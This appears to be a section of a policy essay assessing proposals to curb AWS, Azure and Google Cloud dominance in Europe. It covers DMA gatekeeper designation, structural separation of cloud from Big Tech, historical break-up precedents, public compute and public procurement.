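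On 25 June 2026, the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Amazon and Microsoft should be designated as gatekeepers for AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their long-standing lead, high switching costs and investments that seem to have far outpaced those of competitors. It also found that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud, and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand from AI within their own ecosystems. This supports von Thun's view that AI is strengthening the largest clouds, but it doesn't show that they have denied compute to rival developers.

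The final decision is pending. Designation would give the companies six months to comply, so the duties cannot take effect before June 2027. Stan puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of worldwide sales, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches. A separate inquiry that the Commission opened in November 2025 may matter more for von Thun's proposals. It is examining whether the DMA's duties are effective against unfair cloud practices, and could lead to the amendments his institute wants.

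Von Thun welcomed the June announcement but complained that the Commission had left out Google. In the Open Markets Institute's *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, he warns that this risks giving Google "an unfair advantage" while doing little for alternatives to the three American companies. Google would be well placed to win customers whom the rules freed from AWS or Azure, and it has been gaining market share without them. But regulators often put heavier duties on leading companies than on challengers, and Google is the competitor most able to take business from the other two. Leaving it out for now is defensible if the aim is to lower customers' cloud bills. If the aim is to reduce Europe's dependence on American companies or to protect AI developers from a supplier that sells its own models, von Thun is right, because Google poses the same problem as Amazon and Microsoft.

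### Objections to the Commission's approach

Most of the criticism is aimed at the Commission, whose plans overlap only partly with von Thun's. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group, says the Commission confuses size with gatekeeping. An app store is clearly a gateway, because developers go through it to reach people with a particular phone. A bank that keeps its records on Azure, however, reaches its customers through its own website, and few of them know whose servers it uses. The Commission can reply that its case rests on lock-in as well as size, and that legislators chose to include cloud computing in the DMA. But because lock-in gives Microsoft power over the bank without putting Microsoft between the bank and its customers, it is a good reason to regulate Azure but a weaker reason to do so under a law about gateways.

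In *Gatekeepers in the Cloud*, a study for the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, Manganelli likewise finds that the DMA's model of a platform fits the cloud badly, but he looks for solutions within the act and argues for "cloud neutrality". Von Thun's institute also told the Commission that parts of the DMA do not suit cloud and AI services well, and that these services will probably need sector-specific rules and antitrust cases too. It still wants the Commission to designate the providers as gatekeepers first and amend the duties afterwards. That would give customers some protection sooner, but the Commission may spend the first years in court defending duties written for other businesses.

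CSIS sees a clash between the DMA and the Data Act, and AWS argues that the EU already regulates the cloud through the Data Act. The two laws overlap on switching. The Data Act applies to cloud providers of all sizes, and Pritchard points out to customers that it bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. The institute replies that the ban covers only customers who leave completely. Providers may still charge customers who use two clouds side by side, but no more than their costs. The Data Act also does not stop a provider from giving its partner cheaper chips. The Commission could avoid most of the clash by leaving switching to the Data Act and using the DMA against favouritism, but it would first have to make the amendments.

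The Brussels think tank CERRE makes its own proposals for cloud competition policy in *Competition and Regulation of Cloud Computing Services* (2024). The report had support or input from Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone and the French and Irish telecoms regulators, Arcep and ComReg, though CERRE says these members are not responsible for its contents. Both this report and the one by Analysys Mason came out before von Thun's report with Hanley, so neither is a reply to him.

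AWS also warns that extra rules could deter investment in Europe. Amazon has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the institute's proposals do carry that risk. Portability rules should do little harm to a provider whose customers want to stay. But a regulator that set the price of chip time too low would discourage companies from building data centres, and in a shortage the start-ups von Thun wants to protect would be among the first to be unable to get computing power.

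## Separating cloud from Big Tech, and publicly funded compute

Equal-treatment rules leave Amazon with a motive to break them. As long as it owns both AWS and AI models, it can profit from favouring those models in ways an inspector may never find. Von Thun would remove the motive by requiring the two businesses to have different owners.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Amazon makes $2 million a year from renting chips to a start-up. If Amazon slowed the start-up's computing, the start-up would go out of business and Amazon's own models would bring in $3 million in extra profit, leaving Amazon $1 million better off. An independent AWS that did the same would lose the $2 million and gain nothing. It would therefore want the start-up's servers to run well, and no regulator would have to check how it allocates its chips.

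Von Thun and Hanley think structural remedies, such as a forced sale, are simpler and more robust than conduct rules, which an authority has to design and monitor and which soon become outdated in fast-moving markets. They complain that Google largely designed the remedies that ended the European Commission's cases against it, and that critics then accused it of not complying. A sale is not that simple either, since someone has to decide which data centres, engineers and contracts go to which company, but that work eventually ends, unlike monitoring.

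### Where to cut

Von Thun and Hanley's 2024 report describes three possible separations. The first would make the largest technology companies sell their cloud businesses, so that they could not use those businesses to favour their own AI services. The second would separate foundation models from operating systems. Google, for example, could not own both its Gemini models and Android, because it could use Android to put Gemini on phones on terms unavailable to competitors. The third would separate chips from cloud services, because a company with both can design its chips to work best in its own cloud.

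The 2025 proposals concentrate on the cloud. In its *Cloud & AI Development Act* submission, the Open Markets Institute wants Amazon, Google and Microsoft to divest "the bulk" of their cloud operations, but does not say what they could keep.

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) is more precise and includes a draft law. Ramzanali directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American research centre. Under its proposal, a cloud company could rent out servers and the tools for building software on them. It could not own AI models, AI applications or finished software that depends on those services, or share staff or directors with its former parent. Because AWS alone listed 356 products in May 2025, an agency would decide which categories fall on which side, but companies would have to separate even if the agency did not act.

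Separating cloud from Big Tech would split some businesses that companies now report together. *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, Ramzanali's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, puts "Microsoft Cloud" at 63 per cent of Microsoft's revenue. That category includes Office subscriptions, which Microsoft would keep, so a sale of Azure would be considerably smaller than the figure suggests.

The blueprint also exempts data centres that a company uses only for itself. Ramzanali acknowledges that this leaves companies such as Meta free to develop AI on their own computers. Google could presumably sell its cloud business but keep the data centres where it trains Gemini. A start-up would then no longer rent from a competitor, but it would still compete with a company that has far more compute.

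Shareholdings are a more serious gap. If AWS kept Amazon's stake in Anthropic after a split, it would still have a reason to give Anthropic the best chips, so the stake would have to stay with Amazon or go to someone else. American railway law had a similar problem. In 1906 Congress tried to stop railways from carrying coal from their own mines, because a railway that owned a mine could leave rival mines short of wagons. Three years later the Supreme Court decided that the ban did not cover coal from a company in which the railway merely owned shares.

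### Separate management under the same owner

By 2026, von Thun and Colville were calling for "full ownership (or functional) separation". Functional separation would probably give AWS its own board and accounts, tie its managers' pay to AWS's results, and stop them from passing customers' secrets to Amazon's model developers. It would be less disruptive than a sale and easier to reverse if it worked badly.

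But Amazon's shareholders would still collect the extra $1 million in the example above. AWS's managers would have less reason to help Amazon's models, but they would be appointed by people who had as much reason as before. The regulator would therefore have to police the boundary between AWS and the rest of Amazon, which is the kind of work von Thun hoped separation would avoid.

Britain tried functional separation with BT, the former telephone monopoly, which agreed in 2005 to run its local network as a separate division called Openreach. Competitors got better access, but in 2016 the regulator Ofcom concluded that Openreach still had an incentive to put BT's interests first. Ofcom then pressed BT to make Openreach a legally separate company, which BT still owns. The process took more than a decade and did not end the conflict of interest, so functional separation looks like a reasonable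 interim measure but a poor substitute for a sale.

The institute supports its case for divestment by citing *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan 2019), a law article about online platforms in general. Lina Khan had worked at the Open Markets Institute and later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Her article treats both approaches, banning a company from a market and making it run its businesses through separate affiliates, as forms of structural separation. Von Thun's 2025 proposal is closer to the ban.

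### Oil, telephones and electricity

Von Thun and Hanley cite the break-ups of Standard Oil and AT&T as evidence that the United States has used such remedies before. Standard Oil's deals with railways resemble today's compute deals. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* recounts that railways secretly gave the company rebates of up to 50 per cent while farmers and small businesses paid full price. But the article credits utility-style rules on accounting and published rates with ending such deals, so the rebates are a better argument for von Thun's non-discrimination rule than for separation. Von Thun also does not propose to divide AWS the way the Supreme Court divided Standard Oil in 1911, into 34 companies, several of which inherited its business in a particular region.

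AT&T is a much closer precedent. Under a settlement that took effect in 1984, it gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance and equipment businesses. The local companies therefore no longer had an owner whose long-distance service they could favour. They were still monopolies, so the settlement also made them connect every long-distance company on equal terms, which dealt with much of their remaining power. Von Thun wants the same combination of separation and equal access for the cloud. In 2005 one of those local companies bought AT&T and took its name, which helps explain why von Thun and Hanley also want to ban separated businesses from recombining.

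European law also separates networks from the services that use them. Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation for digital sovereignty* (2026) contrasts the cloud with energy and telecommunications, where the EU requires some form of unbundling and guarantees competitors access. The think tank's brief drew on discussions at an event the Open Markets Institute helped organise. The precedent supports functional separation at least as well as it supports a sale, because EU energy law lets some companies keep ownership of their transmission networks if they run them independently.

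### Regulation 1/2003 and the American alternative

Von Thun and Hanley concede that EU antitrust law favours rules on conduct. Under Regulation 1/2003, the Commission can impose a structural remedy only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. Amazon could therefore answer a demand to sell AWS by offering equal access, independent audits and a promise not to favour its own models. The Commission would have to show that these measures would be less effective than a sale. Von Thun's doubts about monitoring would support that case, but evidence that AWS had broken earlier promises would support it much more strongly.

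In 2024 von Thun and Hanley thought this reluctance was weakening, because the Commission had indicated it might make Google sell part of its advertising business. But when the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, it let the company propose its own remedy first, and Google proposed changes that didn't include a sale. That same month an American judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Both decisions suggest that authorities remain cautious about break-ups even after proving an abuse.

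The EU is reviewing the regulation. A consultation closed in October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* page. In *Effective enforcement of antitrust proceedings* (2025), the consumer organisation BEUC asked for clearer rules on the remedies available. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reported that the Commission expected member states to reach agreement from 2027. Using a revised regulation against AWS would then still require bringing and winning a case.

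The Digital Markets Act offers another, slower route. It lets the Commission consider structural remedies against a gatekeeper that systematically breaks its duties, which generally requires at least three findings of non-compliance within eight years. Merger control suits von Thun's approach better. Cleary Gottlieb's *EC Publishes 2025 Competition Policy Report* describes a preference for structural remedies in merger cases. It reports that the Commission let the technology investor Prosus take over a food-delivery company on condition that Prosus substantially reduce its 27.4 per cent stake in a competitor, Delivery Hero. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is about the same size. But the Commission could impose that condition because Prosus needed approval for a new deal, and Amazon needs no such approval to keep AWS, which it has owned since it started the business.

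New U.S. legislation would be the most direct way to separate all three companies, and Ramzanali's draft is meant for Congress. But Ramzanali told The American Prospect that earlier bipartisan bills on separation in digital markets had lacked the momentum to pass.

Ramzanali's plan also conflicts with von Thun's European aims. The Vanderbilt blueprint would restrict foreign adversaries' ownership of American cloud providers, and the essay suggests capping foreign companies' ownership at, say, 25 per cent and requiring directors to be US citizens. Under those rules, Europeans could not take over an independent AWS. An American break-up on these terms would leave the cloud under American control, although the Open Markets Institute says divestment would "resolve geopolitical concerns".

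### What a break-up would change

Separating AWS, Azure and Google Cloud from their parent companies would reduce the number of stages of the AI supply chain that one company controls. But each would start with the same share of the cloud market it had before, so the institute's claim that separation would "reduce market concentration" is wrong about the cloud, at least at first.

The shares might change later, since Microsoft would have no cloud of its own to favour by charging more for its software on rival clouds after it sold Azure. But separation would not address egress fees, because an independent AWS would have as much reason as Amazon to keep customers from leaving. It could also still sell priority access to the highest bidder. Von Thun is therefore right to combine separation with utility rules.

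Separating chips from clouds is harder to defend now that Google's TPUs are among the most serious alternatives to Nvidia's chips. An independent TPU company might sell more widely, because Amazon would probably rather buy from a specialist than from Google. But it would lose engineers who can adjust the chips, data centres and models together, and a guaranteed customer for each new design. Amazon's chip business would face the same risk. Nvidia sells some cloud services but makes most of its money from chips, so the separation would hurt its challengers more.

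*Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the American research group AI Now Institute, suggests that governments could stop chip designers from investing in AI developers, a form of separation that would apply to Nvidia. The ban would cover Nvidia's investment in Anthropic and weaken Nvidia's ability to influence the market by investing in its customers. It would not lower Nvidia's share of chip sales or make CUDA code easier to move to other chips, and some developers would lose a source of money. It is still better targeted than separating chips from clouds, which could wait until Nvidia has stronger competitors.

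### Efficiency, investment and trade

Integration can improve products as well as shut out competitors. Von Thun and Hanley write that a company with both models and operating systems can integrate its AI "more seamlessly", and that one with both chips and clouds can fit each to the other. They see these as ways to lock in customers, but the customers may also get faster and cheaper services. Separate companies could reproduce some of the benefits by contract, though they would have to negotiate design changes that a single company can make on its own. The loss from separation would probably be smallest for ordinary storage and largest for training new models on new chips.

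Ramzanali rejects the claim that regulation will stifle innovation, arguing that without regulation the hyperscalers can block promising AI applications before they succeed. That is a plausible prediction, but the harm from splitting up a working engineering team is more certain. A sensible law would let model developers sign technical agreements with cloud companies, provided other developers could get the same terms.

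Separation would affect investment differently at each of the three companies. AWS makes 66 per cent of Amazon's profits, according to Ramzanali's essay, so an independent AWS could fund a lot of building itself. Google Cloud could no longer draw on Google's search profits. The Open Markets Institute wants to end such cross-subsidies because they helped the three companies absorb losses while gaining market share. But while chips are scarce, these subsidies also pay for data centres that outside developers can rent.

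Shareholders might not lose money. They would own shares in two companies instead of one, and Ramzanali cites investors and former executives who believe the parts would be worth more separately. Some customers might also prefer a cloud provider that doesn't compete with them. Still, the boards of Amazon, Microsoft and Google could have spun off their clouds at any time. That they haven't suggests either that they expect to lose money or that they value the control von Thun wants to take away.

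A European order for Amazon to sell AWS would also provoke Washington. After the Commission fined Google in September 2025, Donald Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. Von Thun could reply that this pressure is a reason for Europe to reduce its dependence, but the dependence also makes retaliation more painful. Europe would be safer if it built alternatives before ordering a break-up.

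Tech Policy Press' *What the EU Needs to Do to Challenge Big Tech Cloud Dominance* recommends starting with short-term, clearly achievable measures. It discusses an expert roundtable that the institute held with the European Policy Centre before publishing *Engineering the Cloud Commons*. ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, concentrates on making it easier for customers to choose between clouds. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, commissioned ECIPE's study, so the study would be unlikely to recommend selling Google Cloud. But easier switching is also the part of von Thun's programme that Europe can carry out soonest.

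### A limited role for the state

The Open Markets Institute's summary of von Thun's report with Lavin describes two uses for public compute: hosting sensitive public data, and serving researchers, non-profits, start-ups and others whom the market serves badly. For example, a hospital might keep patient records in a publicly run data centre, and a university laboratory might get chips for an experiment it could not otherwise afford. Von Thun does not want governments to replace Amazon with a state-owned cloud, and banks and retailers would continue to use private clouds.

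In its submission to the Commission, the institute also warns against building data centres that nobody needs. It wants reports on capacity before the state decides what to build, because participants at a Commission workshop in June 2025 learned that nobody knew how much cloud capacity Europe had. It also doubted that demand from AI would keep growing, citing signs of diminishing returns from training very large models. That doubt looks weaker now, because the cloud market has kept growing fast and the hyperscalers have again raised their spending on data centres. Reporting on capacity is still a good idea, but governments should not delay all building until the figures are complete.

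Britain's Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, comes close to von Thun's model. The government spent £225 million on it, and its 5,448 Nvidia chips mainly serve researchers. The EU's AI gigafactories are much larger, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several of them. They combine public and private money and are meant to train very large models. The institute thinks Europe should not assume that this approach is the future.

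Even €20 billion of public compute cannot give Europe a competitor to Amazon, because private companies spend far more. Amazon plans to spend that much in less than six weeks of 2026, and its separate European Sovereign Cloud alone will cost €7.8 billion, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). One gigafactory would have about as many chips as the Norwegian venture plans to install for OpenAI alone.

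But it could do a great deal for the users von Thun has in mind. If a start-up or university needs 1,000 chips for 90 days, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips could serve 100 such projects at once, or about 400 a year if it were always full. Isambard-AI could serve about 20 a year. These estimates are generous, since computers break down and some chips would sit idle between projects, but they suggest that one gigafactory could support a large share of Europe's smaller AI projects, provided that its chips did not all go to one developer of enormous models.

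A public data centre needs continued state funding after it is built, because private companies buy new chips every year or two and it would soon be slow by comparison. Officials also have to choose between applicants, and may prefer famous universities or politically attractive companies. If the centre charges too little, it may take business from the small private clouds that von Thun wants to help. Renting capacity from those clouds and giving it to researchers would avoid some of these problems. It would also give the clouds customers other than Microsoft and OpenAI.

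### Public purchasing

Governments already buy large amounts of cloud services, and the institute wants them to reserve "a sizeable proportion" of contracts for smaller providers, particularly European ones. Providers that win contracts would have to use open standards and let customers move their data elsewhere. The institute also proposes a public marketplace where buyers could compare prices and terms. In the Financial Times, von Thun asked public institutions to stop "defaulting to the dominant providers", a milder demand than reserving a share of contracts.

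Government contracts may do more for European providers than public data centres would. Warso and Singh argue in their brief for Open Future that European providers need customers and fair competition more than subsidies. Clingendael likewise sees procurement rules as a way to encourage a broader move away from American clouds. A five-year government contract can help a small company borrow to expand, and private customers may trust a provider that already manages a tax office's records.

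But moving those records would cost money, and the new provider might offer fewer services or fail more often. A preference for European companies could also conflict with the EU's commitments under the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which opens many public contracts to American bidders. Reserving contracts for smaller providers of any nationality would be easier to defend, though some money would go to American companies such as CoreWeave. Governments could start with new systems, where switching is cheapest, and sensitive data, where independence matters most.

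Neither purchasing nor public compute ends dependence on Nvidia. The Republic of Agora reports that governments' sovereign AI projects were on track to bring the company $20 billion in revenue in one fiscal year. In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) doubt that co-financing gigafactories would change the incentives in a market that American companies dominate. They warn that if AI models became cheap and interchangeable, Europe would instead depend on the companies that make the chips and run the models at scale. Nvidia's influence also extends beyond chips, as Kaltheuner and Saari report that it bought Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models.

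A hospital whose records sit in a public data centre is still better protected from an American court order, even if the centre uses Nvidia's chips, because the installed chips give Washington no way to obtain the records. But Washington could stop the sale of replacements, and a public centre would have no more bargaining power over Nvidia than a private cloud of the same size. Governments could buy some chips from AMD or other designers to spread the risk, though researchers would then have to adapt their CUDA programs.
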